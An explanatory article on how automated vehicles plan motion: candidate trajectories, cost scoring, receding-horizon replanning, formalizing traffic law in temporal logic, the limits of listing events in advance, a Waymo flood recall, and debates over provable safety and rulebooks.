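# How automated vehicles plan for safety: generating possible futures, scoring them, and accounting for crash risk beyond the planning horizon

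## How an automated car plans its next few seconds

In an automated car, a computer controls the steering, acceleration and braking for part or all of a trip. The software works out what is around the car, chooses a path and a speed, and turns that choice into commands for the motor, brakes and steering. Choosing the path and speed is called motion planning, and the program that does it is the planner. Engineers call the planner's own car the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users.

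A planner plans in this much detail only a few seconds ahead. The car drives the first fraction of a second of that plan, then the planner starts again with new information. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next.

An example with invented but ordinary distances illustrates the planning loop. The ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a street with one lane each way. A delivery van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, its rear bumper 40 m ahead. In the other lane, a car approaches from 120 m away, also at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle can stop behind the van, pass it immediately using the oncoming lane, or slow down and then decide.

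### From sensor readings to a forecast

The cycle begins with sensing. Cameras detect colour and text, so the car uses them to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar uses laser light to measure the surroundings in three dimensions. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain and fog, as the robotaxi company Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car's own location and movement.

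The software uses these readings to estimate the state, which consists of the positions, speeds and headings of the ego vehicle and other road users at one moment, together with the road layout and the signals. Gammelli and colleagues give the stricter definition used in control theory, where a state is a set of variables that, given the inputs, is sufficient to determine how the system will develop. A traffic state does not meet this definition because it omits the oncoming driver's intentions and whether the courier is about to climb back into the van.

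Prediction has to fill that gap. A planner called PDM-Closed shows the step at its simplest. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and a version with a learned add-on won that year's nuPlan contest. It is not a new planner, but every step of its cycle is in plain view. Its forecast has each road user carry on at constant velocity for 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. In the van scene, the van stays where it is and the oncoming car covers 80 m. Nobody would call this subtle, yet it beat every learned planner in the authors' own comparison. (In nuPlan the simulator supplies an error-free state, so PDM-Closed never has to cope with a bad sensor reading.)

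### Proposing and comparing trajectories

Planning usually has layers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes three. Route planning picks the streets, behaviour planning chooses whether to follow, yield or change lanes, and trajectory planning computes the motion over the next few seconds. Only the last two concern the van.

A trajectory is a path with times attached. A car could follow the same path past the van at 10 m/s or at 5 m/s, but these are different trajectories, and one may be safe when the other is not. A candidate trajectory is one that the planner considers before it chooses. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions (the centre of the lane and 1 m to either side).

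It then simulates each candidate over its planning horizon, the length of time for which a planner generates and checks states, which is 4 seconds here. The simulation includes the steering controller and a simple model of how a car turns, so the planner evaluates the movement the car would make rather than the line it was given. A generated future is the sequence of states that a model predicts for one candidate, including those of other road users. Some planners produce these futures with a world model, which is a learned model of how a scene develops.

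Comparing futures requires some statement of what is good and what is bad. Three terms recur.

- A **safety goal** is a condition or measure on outcomes, such as no collision or a low risk of injury.
- A **hard constraint** is a condition that a plan must meet to be considered at all, whatever its other merits.
- A **cost** is a number that grows with whatever the designers want less of: lost time, harsh braking, small gaps to other vehicles.

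In its standard form, the planner adds up the cost over the horizon:

$$J = h(x_N) + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} g(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the control input (steering and acceleration), $g$ is the cost of one step, and $h$ is the cost of the plan's final state. A model of the car's motion links each state to the next. The planner searches for the inputs that minimize $J$ while satisfying the hard constraints. Many planners maximize a score instead, which works the same way.

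If hitting the van only adds a large cost to a candidate plan, large enough savings elsewhere could in principle outweigh it. If avoiding the collision is a hard constraint, the planner rejects every candidate that hits the van, however smooth or quick. The planner then needs a fallback in case no candidates remain. PDM-Closed picks its highest-scoring candidate, but if even that one is predicted to collide within 2 seconds, it replaces the plan with an emergency stop.

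The planner can only choose a manoeuvre it has proposed, however good its scoring rule is. Suppose the van and the ego vehicle are each 2 m wide and the van stands in the middle of the lane. Shifting 1 m to the side would still leave them overlapping by 1 m, so none of PDM-Closed's 15 candidates gets past the van.

### Driving the first fraction of a second

The planner now has a trajectory several seconds long, but the car uses very little of it. In model predictive control, or receding-horizon control, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the car solves the problem over a finite horizon, applies only the first control input, measures its state again, shifts the horizon forward and solves again. Discarding the rest of the plan and starting over from the new state is called replanning. It lets the car correct for a wrong forecast before the error has grown large.

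The parts of the loop run at their own rates rather than taking strict turns, and each uses the latest output of the others. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone's object detector runs about 30 times a second, its trajectory planner about 10 times and its flight controller about 200 times. A car's software is structured similarly. A slower planner works from an older state. Dauner and colleagues measured 91 milliseconds for one PDM-Closed plan, and a car at 10 m/s travels 0.9 m in that time.

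A simulated left turn in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) shows why automated cars keep replanning. The ego vehicle moves to the right to let an ambulance through, returns to its lane and plans to cross the junction because a waiting driver shows no sign of moving. That driver then cuts in abruptly. Four planning steps after planning to cross, the ego vehicle is braking hard, and it then follows the other car. The plan to cross was reasonable at the time, and the car had carried out only the start of it.

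Replanning also lets the car slow down first and decide later. At a gentle 2 m/s², a car needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle holds that speed, it must begin to brake within 15 m, or 1.5 seconds, to stop gently behind the van. If it instead brakes at once to 5 m/s and holds that speed, it then needs only 6.25 m to stop, and the last moment to begin a gentle stop moves from 1.5 seconds to 5.5 seconds. This adds a few seconds of travel time, but by 5.5 seconds the oncoming car, if it has kept its speed, is within 20 m of the van, and the planner no longer has to predict whether it will yield.

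A planner can arrive at this option without a rule for it. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) simulates a related case, with a slow vehicle ahead and two oncoming vehicles. The ego vehicle slows, and its planned path for passing changes over successive plans as new observations narrow down where the other vehicles will be. The slowing results from the sequence of plans rather than from a lower target speed set in advance.

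### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, a separate program handles each of these steps. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each passes on a description that an engineer can read. If the car brakes for nothing, the engineer can check whether perception reported an obstacle that wasn't there. But errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light can become a plan to drive through the junction. Detail gets lost too. Kapse notes that object detectors typically pass on a box and a label. A box labelled "van" leaves out the hazard lights and open rear doors, from which a human driver would know not to wait behind it.

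An end-to-end system uses a learned model to map sensor data directly to a trajectory, and engineers train the whole model for the final driving task. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when a small neural network called ALVINN turned road images and laser readings into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that many current systems keep an internal map, a list of objects or a forecast. They still count as end-to-end because training shapes all of these around the final plan. According to the survey, a practical reason to produce a trajectory rather than a steering angle is that a separate program can check the trajectory against the road edge and other vehicles before the car follows it.

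In a modular system, scoring naturally belongs in the planning module, but an end-to-end system may have no scoring step. Alpamayo 1, a model from the chip maker Nvidia that takes in camera images and text, writes out its reasoning and then generates a trajectory. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it produces one trajectory by default. A setting raises the number, but the system then needs a way to choose among them. Models of this size are also hard to run within the planning cycle. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that one pass of Alpamayo 1 takes 704 milliseconds, during which the car travels 7 m towards the van, and cuts the time to 155 milliseconds.

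Scoring can also sit inside the learned model. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, start from camera images, sample trajectories that the car could physically drive, and train a network to give each one a cost between a fixed minimum and maximum. Because the costs are explicit, an outside signal can change them without retraining:

$$C^{\text{repair}} = (1 - E)\,C + E\,C_{\max}$$

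$C$ is the learned cost of a candidate at one moment, and $E$ is an external penalty between 0 and 1, for instance from a program that monitors traffic rules. Suppose costs run from 0 to 10 and the network gives the pass a cost of 2. With $E = 0$ the cost stays at 2, with $E = 0.5$ it rises to 6, and with $E = 1$ it reaches the maximum of 10. Even the maximum cost only discourages the pass and doesn't forbid it.

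The check can also come after the model. Waymo describes a design between the two types in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A learned decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the ego vehicle's trajectories, and the system also represents objects and road geometry explicitly. A separate onboard layer then tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable but gives no figure for how often it blocks a trajectory.

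Companies with competing products disagree about how much of this structure a safe car needs. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts Tesla's single network with rivals' separate modules and argues that the single network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, objects in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models "still hallucinate".

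### What the van leaves open

Neither architecture settles what the ego vehicle should do about the van. Stopping behind it avoids a collision but may leave the car there until the courier finishes the round, while passing means driving on the wrong side of the road. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues added scenes to nuPlan in which a parked vehicle blocks the lane. They gave zero to any planner that got stuck behind the vehicle, and they had to switch off the penalty for driving against traffic. PDM-Closed, which scores 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenes, scored 9 on these, and most of the other planners scored 0. A planner can also fail after getting past the obstacle, as in a similar scene in *RAPiD* (2026), where a learned planner clears the parked vehicle and then keeps drifting into the oncoming lane.

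The ego vehicle also has to predict what other road users will do. The oncoming driver may hold their speed, brake to let the ego vehicle through, or speed up to get there first, and their choice may depend on what the ego vehicle does. The van may pull away. A pedestrian in front of it, hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, may step out. A constant-velocity forecast includes only one of these possible futures.

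How far ahead the planner looks affects how early it can find a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle passes the van at a steady 10 m/s, moving into the oncoming lane 15 m before it reaches the van and returning to its own lane 6.5 seconds from now. If the oncoming car keeps its speed, the two meet head-on after 6 seconds. A planner with an 8-second horizon finds that crash immediately, provided its forecast stays accurate that long. With a 4-second horizon, the generated future ends with the ego vehicle in the oncoming lane, level with the van's rear bumper and 40 m from the oncoming car. No collision has occurred by then, so the candidate looks safe. Replanning helps here because the crash falls within the horizon two seconds later, when braking at 3 m/s² can still stop the ego vehicle about 3 m short of the van.

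With a 2-second horizon, the planner predicts the crash only once the ego vehicle is already beside the van. Replanning helps only if an acceptable plan still exists at the next planning step. Gammelli and colleagues call this property persistent feasibility and treat it as something designers must build in. In some states, known as inevitable collision states, no acceptable plan remains even though no collision has occurred yet.

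## Why traffic events cannot all be specified in advance

Engineers cannot keep a car out of such states on open roads by listing, before it drives, every event it could meet and the right response to each. Such a list would let the planner look up a response instead of predicting one, but the approach fails for four reasons: the number of combinations, the wording of traffic law, conflicts between rules, and things that did not exist when the engineers wrote the list. Engineers can still write individual rules with complete precision, and one such rule illustrates the benefits and requirements of formal logic.

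### One traffic rule in formal logic

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic, so that a program can check whether a behaviour meets it. Researchers often write traffic rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always" and "until", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll used it in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) to translate German rules for dual carriageways, such as motorways.

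Under the German traffic code, drivers must not speed up while another vehicle is overtaking them. As a formula, this becomes:

$$\Box\,\big((\text{right}_{ij} \land \text{near}_{ij}) \Rightarrow \lnot\,\text{acc}_i\big)$$

- $\Box$ means "always": the part in brackets must hold at every time step.
- $i$ is the vehicle that has to obey the rule, here the ego vehicle, and $j$ is another vehicle.
- $\text{right}_{ij}$ is true when $i$ is to the right of $j$, and $\text{near}_{ij}$ is true when the two are close together.
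- $\land$ means "and", $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then", and $\lnot$ means "not".
- $\text{acc}_i$ is true when $i$ is accelerating.

This formula means that the ego vehicle never accelerates while it is to the right of another vehicle and close to it. Esterle and colleagues convert each formula into a small program that checks the scene at every time step and flags any violation.

The program needs numerical thresholds for "close" and "accelerating", and Esterle and colleagues chose 3 m and 0.5 m/s². Some tolerance makes sense, since measured acceleration is never exactly zero. But an ego vehicle can satisfy the formula and still break the law by accelerating at 0.4 m/s² for ten seconds while the other driver is trying to get past, which adds 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h, to its speed.

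The ban on passing on the right needs two more operators, because it concerns a sequence of positions. The forbidden sequence is:

$$\text{behind}_{ij} \land \bigcirc\,\big(\text{behind}_{ij}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{right}_{ij}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{infront}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\bigcirc$ means "at the next time step" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". Vehicle $i$ starts behind $j$, stays behind until it is on the right of $j$, and stays on the right until it is in front. The full rule forbids this sequence unless $i$ is in a diverging or acceleration lane, traffic is dense, or the road is in a built-up area and is not a motorway. These exceptions come from the traffic code. The code also has an exception for deceleration lanes, where drivers may pass slow traffic at a "moderate speed", but the formula omits it.

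Several of the numbers in these rules have little or no basis in the code itself:

| What the rule refers to | Number in the formula | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A "substantially higher" speed when overtaking | 10 km/h faster | A court ruling about trucks, applied to cars |
| Dense traffic | 8 or more vehicles within 20 m | Chosen by Esterle and colleagues |
| The approaching end of a lane | 55 m left at a German site, 20 m at a Chinese one | The German lane narrows much earlier |
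| Enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes | Includes 1 second of reaction time | Chosen by Esterle and colleagues |

Such choices affect when the rule applies. For example, if each vehicle in a slow queue takes up 15 m of lane, the 40 m of road around the ego vehicle holds about five vehicles on a two-lane carriageway, so the queue does not count as dense traffic under the definition in the table.

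Esterle and colleagues then replayed recorded traffic from the two sites. At both, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese one. An earlier check of the same rule had found far fewer violations. Esterle and colleagues attributed the difference to the reaction time they had added, so the percentages depend on the reaction time chosen as well as on how people drove.

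### How much of the law researchers have formalized

Esterle and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, road signs and poor visibility, and postponed the formulas for lane choice and right of way.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, took a broader approach. They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They skipped some rules, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others in two. The program takes the car's assessment of the scene and its planned actions as input, and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" for a legal duty or "should" for a recommendation. If the input includes seriously reduced visibility, for instance, the output is that the car must switch on its headlights and should switch on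 its fog lights.

The program returns a result in about a millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle. But Collenette and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid, in three situations: a traffic light, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn. The program also needs a correct description of the scene from the car.

Later research has covered more of traffic law, but not all of it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe work by Maierhofer and colleagues that began with motorway rules and moved on to right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Most projects still cover only part of the law, and Manas and colleagues call it daunting to encode even one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keep it up to date. Planners do use the rules that have been encoded. The 2026 simulation with the ambulance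 and the left turn, described earlier, used signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that also measures how much a driver keeps or breaks a rule by. If the rule requires a 30 m gap and the actual gap is 28 m, the result is a 2 m shortfall rather than just "false".

Language models could do some of the translation. In a system by Cai and colleagues, which Manas and colleagues review, a search program finds the traffic laws that apply to the scene and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model determines that the car should stop. The same model could work in another country if engineers gave it that country's laws. But it could also produce a rule that doesn't exist, misinterpret an exception or give different answers to the same question, and Manas and colleagues consider such errors unacceptable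 in a car. They think it is safer for legal experts to write each rule in a restricted form of English, which an ordinary program then converts to logic the same way every time, although this method still requires people to write the rules.

### Too many combinations

Ten factors can describe the street with the delivery van: the ego vehicle's speed and its distance from the van, the van's position in the lane, the oncoming car's distance and speed, a pedestrian's position and speed, the width of the road, the grip of its surface, and the light. If each factor has ten possible values, there are $10^{10}$ different scenes. A program that checks one scene per millisecond needs $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days, to check them all.

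Adding a cyclist's position and speed, the distance and speed of a car behind, and the slope of the road brings the total to fifteen factors. These give $10^{15}$ scenes, which would take the same program about 32,000 years. A thousand computers would cut that to 32 years, but each extra factor would multiply the time by ten.

Each of these scenes describes a single moment. If each of the original $10^{10}$ can develop in ten different ways in every one of the next eight seconds, there are $10^{18}$ sequences to check, which takes about 32 million years on one computer. Ten values per factor can also be too coarse to separate a safe stop from a crash. Suppose one value covers all speeds from 10 to 12 m/s, so the list has a single entry for 10 m/s and 11.9 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² with the van 30 m ahead, it stops after 25 m from 10 m/s, but from 11.9 m/s it needs 35 m and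 hits the van.

There are too many possible traffic scenes to go through one at a time. This is less of a problem for logical rules, because one formula can cover a whole class of scenes. The overtaking rule above is one line long and applies to any two vehicles at any speed. But the number of cases grows again when engineers want to know how a large set of such rules and road users will interact. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach within set limits, and Manas and colleagues point out that the number of those states explodes as the system grows. They also warn that rules that work well in the scenarios they were designed for can fail in unusual combinations of events.

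### Vague terms and exceptions

Lawmakers often leave wording vague on purpose and rely on drivers and courts to apply it sensibly. The UK Highway Code, for example, includes a legal duty to be considerate to other road users. Collenette and colleagues left this duty undefined. Their program returns the instruction that the car must show consideration, and the car's own software has to interpret it.

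One car that Collenette and colleagues simulated obeyed every "must" that it could interpret and ignored every "should". It stopped at red lights but turned right across oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car. They judged that it was driving legally in the strict sense but would still have failed a driving test.

Engineers can put a number on a vague term by asking lawyers, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for the "sufficient" following distance in German law. Maierhofer and colleagues also drew on court decisions and on the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 50 m at 100 km/h. Engineers can also take the number from recorded driving. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of lane changes to decide how far a car may drift sideways before it interferes with others. This method brings the rule close to what drivers expect,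 but it risks copying their bad habits. If a quarter of lane changes leave too little room behind, normal driving is a doubtful standard for a safe gap.

Whichever method they use to turn traffic rules into formulas, developers tend not to record their reasoning. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, criticize direct translations of the traffic code for this reason. Their example is a pedestrian about to cross near a marked crossing but outside the markings. A developer may reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may believe that the crossing gives them priority and walk out. A rule that specifies only when the car must stop does not record which pedestrian the developer had in mind. Salem and colleagues propose recording such assumptions in a database that links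 each rule to its source, so that others can find and question them.

Exceptions to rules add more vague terms. Manas and Paschke's framework, which the 2025 survey describes, prohibits crossing a solid line but lets a car cross to get around a stalled vehicle, "if done with caution". If the centre line in the van scene is solid, the planner would need a definition of caution and would have to decide whether a van with its hazard lights on and its courier up the street counts as stalled.

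### Rules that conflict

Two traffic rules can each be clear and still require opposite actions. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way. Where a lane ends, however, drivers in the continuing lane must alternate with merging vehicles, letting them in one at a time. The traffic code does not make merging an exception to right of way, so Esterle and colleagues conclude that the two rules contradict each other. Courts often divide the blame after a crash in such a merge, but a planner has to decide whether the ego vehicle lets the other car in.

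Collenette and colleagues did not check their 313 rules for conflicts, though they believe checking the legally binding ones would be practical. Even checking all 313 in pairs is a small job compared with the previous calculation. There are 48,828 pairs, and a program that checked one per millisecond would finish in less than a minute. It could find many contradictions this way, but some may appear only when three or more rules apply, or only in certain scenes.

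Once two rules are found to contradict each other, one still has to be given priority. The Highway Code implies an order for some cases. A police officer's signals override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed this order but did not build it into their program. In other cases somebody has to choose the order, for instance by writing a rulebook, a list of rules ranked by importance. People will disagree about the ranking. Salem and colleagues point out that passengers may want the car to brake for a pedestrian only when a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian wants it to slow down early.

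### Things that were not on the list

Even with unlimited computing power, precise laws and no contradictions, engineers could list only what they knew at the time. A list written in 2010 would not have included rental e-scooters, which now mix with traffic in many cities at speeds between those of a pedestrian and a car. More computing power does not help, because a program can only combine the factors that someone has given it. Salem and colleagues make the general point that developers can never fully define a system's operating conditions while designing it.

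Broad categories solve part of this problem. A rule against hitting any object on the road covers e-scooters without naming them, as long as the sensors detect them. But the planner must still predict where an e-scooter will be in three seconds, and a model trained on pedestrians and cyclists may predict its position incorrectly.

Familiar road users can change their behaviour too, sometimes because of the automated cars themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a car that has driven a million miles without its test driver stepping in. This record supports a low failure rate only if later traffic resembles the traffic in the test. The paper cites research suggesting that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, which would make later traffic different from the test traffic.

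### A flooded road in San Antonio

An automated vehicle can fail to handle a hazard that its developer has already identified. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

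Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a fault in how they respond to flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and dated 6 May, states that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The software could therefore recognize this kind of hazard, at least in some cases, and began to respond, but its response was wrong for the combination of deep water and a fast road.

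Adding more events to a list might not have prevented this accident, since the software already looked for standing water. A planner also has to decide how much water is too much, but depth is hard to judge from the surface, and stopping in a fast lane is also risky. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps on the day of the accident. These immediate changes did not depend on solving that problem, and the company was still developing the full remedy when it filed the recall.

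Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a few flooded cars are weak evidence of how often its software fails. But they show that engineers can name an event in advance and still get the response wrong. Waymo issued a similar recall the next month because its software could let cars enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

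### Specifying outcomes instead of events

Engineers don't have to name floods or e-scooters if they write the requirement about outcomes. "Do not injure anyone" is a single line, and it applies to events that nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the formal-verification researcher Sanjit Seshia, build a general framework for AI safety around requirements of this kind. It has three parts:

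- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. Engineers can write it by hand or have a computer learn it.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Engineers need a world model to verify the effects of a system's outputs. Without one, they can verify only how the outputs depend on the inputs, for example that the car brakes whenever a sensor reports an obstacle. For automated vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining rules for lawful and appropriate driving with a requirement not to cause physical harm. They do not expect anyone to begin with a complete account of what people want. Their scale of specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for everything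 humans might want in every context. Hand-written specifications for limited properties are at level 3, and control engineers already write these routinely.

This removes the list of events from the specification but moves the difficulty to the world model, which has to predict what each event will lead to. If the model treats a flooded lane as an ordinary wet road, the verifier can correctly prove that driving on is safe in the model, even though the real car would end up in the creek.

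Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and part of their answer is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each time step, and a proof covers $n$ steps. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An 8-second plan with ten steps per second has 80 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only about a 92% probability of safety. Guaranteeing a failure probability below one in a million over the same 8 seconds would require the model to be wrong at most about once in 80 million steps. Many model errors do no harm, so the real car may be much safer than the formula guarantees. But someone has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$, and that is hardest for events the model has never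 encountered.

For human behaviour, they suggest that the model specify a set of possible actions rather than predict a single one, and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. In the van scene, the ego vehicle needs 6.5 seconds to pass the van and return to its lane. If the oncoming car holds its speed of 10 m/s, a safe pass requires an initial gap of more than 130 m. If the set also includes drivers who accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout, the gap must exceed 172 m. The larger set protects the ego vehicle from more kinds of driver but keeps it waiting behind the van for longer. If the set included every physically possible action by everyone nearby, the ego vehicle would rarely move.

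Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can test explicit beliefs more easily than assumptions hidden in training data. Other difficulties remain even with a good model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague word with disputed cases. A car could also avoid injuring anyone by never driving, so the specification needs other goals and a way to weigh them against safety.

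### Provable, given the assumptions

The researcher David Manheim applied this way of thinking to cars in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He wanted only to show that proofs can be useful for a physical system surrounded by people. He defined safety as not causing accidents, since no car can prevent others from running into it.

Manheim's argument covers software, sensors and driving in turn. Programmers have already proved that certain small operating-system cores are free of whole classes of software error. Engineers can measure how often sensors fail and add spares. For the driving itself, he relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Nobody can yet prove much about the neural networks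 that modern automated cars mainly rely on, so Manheim suggested placing a simpler program between the network and the controls. Engineers can prove that this program is correct, and it would block any action proposed by the network that broke the rules.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that Manheim was following the standard methods of safety engineering, which work well for known hazards. A car in traffic also meets unknown ones. To act cautiously around something unfamiliar, the car must recognize it as unfamiliar, which is possible only if its perception software represents it differently from familiar things. If the software represents a new kind of vehicle in the same way as a bicycle, it cannot detect that caution is needed. Dietterich believes that no one can guarantee this won't happen. He sees the same problem in predicting the behavior of toddlers, deer,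 kangaroos, and people on new kinds of personal transport. He concluded that safety in an open world "cannot be proved".

Manheim accepted that as a general claim but denied that it refuted his narrower one. He compared it to computer security, where programmers can prove that code is free of known technical flaws even though a criminal may trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how much researchers reduce the assumptions. Manheim changed his title accordingly.

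One reader, whom Manheim addresses as Oliver, objected to a sentence in the original post which implied that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He said the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the lane layout. Manheim changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents. Oliver's larger objection was that the proof concerns a simplified world, and that the whole difficulty lies in applying it to real streets. Another reader asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city failed to salt. People don't agree on the answer, so a proof that a car never causes accidents depends on a legal judgement built into the formula.

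In a third objection, one commenter expected the program that blocks unsafe actions either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of his proposal and that it still had unsolved problems, but he did not think they were unsolvable. Neither side gave a working example that would settle the question.

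Dietterich also argued, citing Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, that an organization has to maintain safety after a system enters service by watching for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. Waymo's restrictions after the San Antonio flood are one such correction, although they came only after the company had lost a car in the creek.

### What a proof can cover

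No one can prove that a car will handle every event, but engineers can prove limited properties that hold across enormous numbers of them. Suppose an object is standing still at a distance $d$ ahead. The car's speed is $v$, it starts to brake within $\rho$ seconds without speeding up first, and it then slows by at least $b$. It stops in time if

$$d > v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it needs to stop. The inequality holds for every speed and distance, including values that a list of cases would skip. It also holds whether the object is a van or something nobody has seen before. For a vehicle following another that may brake at any moment, Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that a check of the safe distance is correct.

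At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop, well short of a van 40 m away. On ice, braking might be only 1 m/s², and the car would need 60 m. The inequality remains valid on ice, but a planner that still assumes 5 m/s² will hit the van. Engineers can shrink that assumption, in Dietterich's sense, by having the car estimate the road's grip and slow down when it is poor, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

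A planner also has a much smaller task than someone writing a list in advance, because it examines only what could follow from its current state in the next few seconds. PDM-Closed examines 15 candidates over 4 seconds at ten steps per second, for a total of 600 states, compared with $10^{10}$ scenes in the ten-factor list.

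## Stating safety goals over outcomes and ordering them

A planner can run through 600 states in well under a second, but to choose between candidate plans it needs a number for each safety goal in each generated future and a way to combine those numbers. Writing the individual goals is mostly technical work. Combining them also requires deciding how much delay, discomfort or rule-breaking to accept for a lower chance of a crash.

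### From a goal to a number

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each goal becomes a rule, which is a function that takes one complete future, including the motion of every road user, and returns a number:

$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}$$

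Each rule has a function that assigns a number to every future in $\Xi$, the set of possible futures. A result of 0 means the future fully complies with the rule, and a larger number means a worse violation. Engineers can write the function by hand or fit it to recorded driving.

The obvious rule for a 45 km/h speed limit returns 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Censi and colleagues don't find this very useful. A car that had to exceed the limit briefly, to get clear of a danger, would have no reason to slow down again. They prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the largest excess. Most goals have a yes-or-no version and a graded one:

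| Goal | Yes-or-no version | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 1 if the car ever exceeds it | Time above the limit × largest excess |
| Do not collide | 1 if there is a collision | Speed at impact, or kinetic energy transferred to people |
| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 if the gap falls below $C_0$ | $\max(0,\; C_0 - \text{smallest gap})$ |
| Change lanes well before a junction | 1 if the change comes too late | Number of metres too late |

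$C_0$ is the smallest acceptable gap, and the graded version measures the shortfall, as signal temporal logic does.

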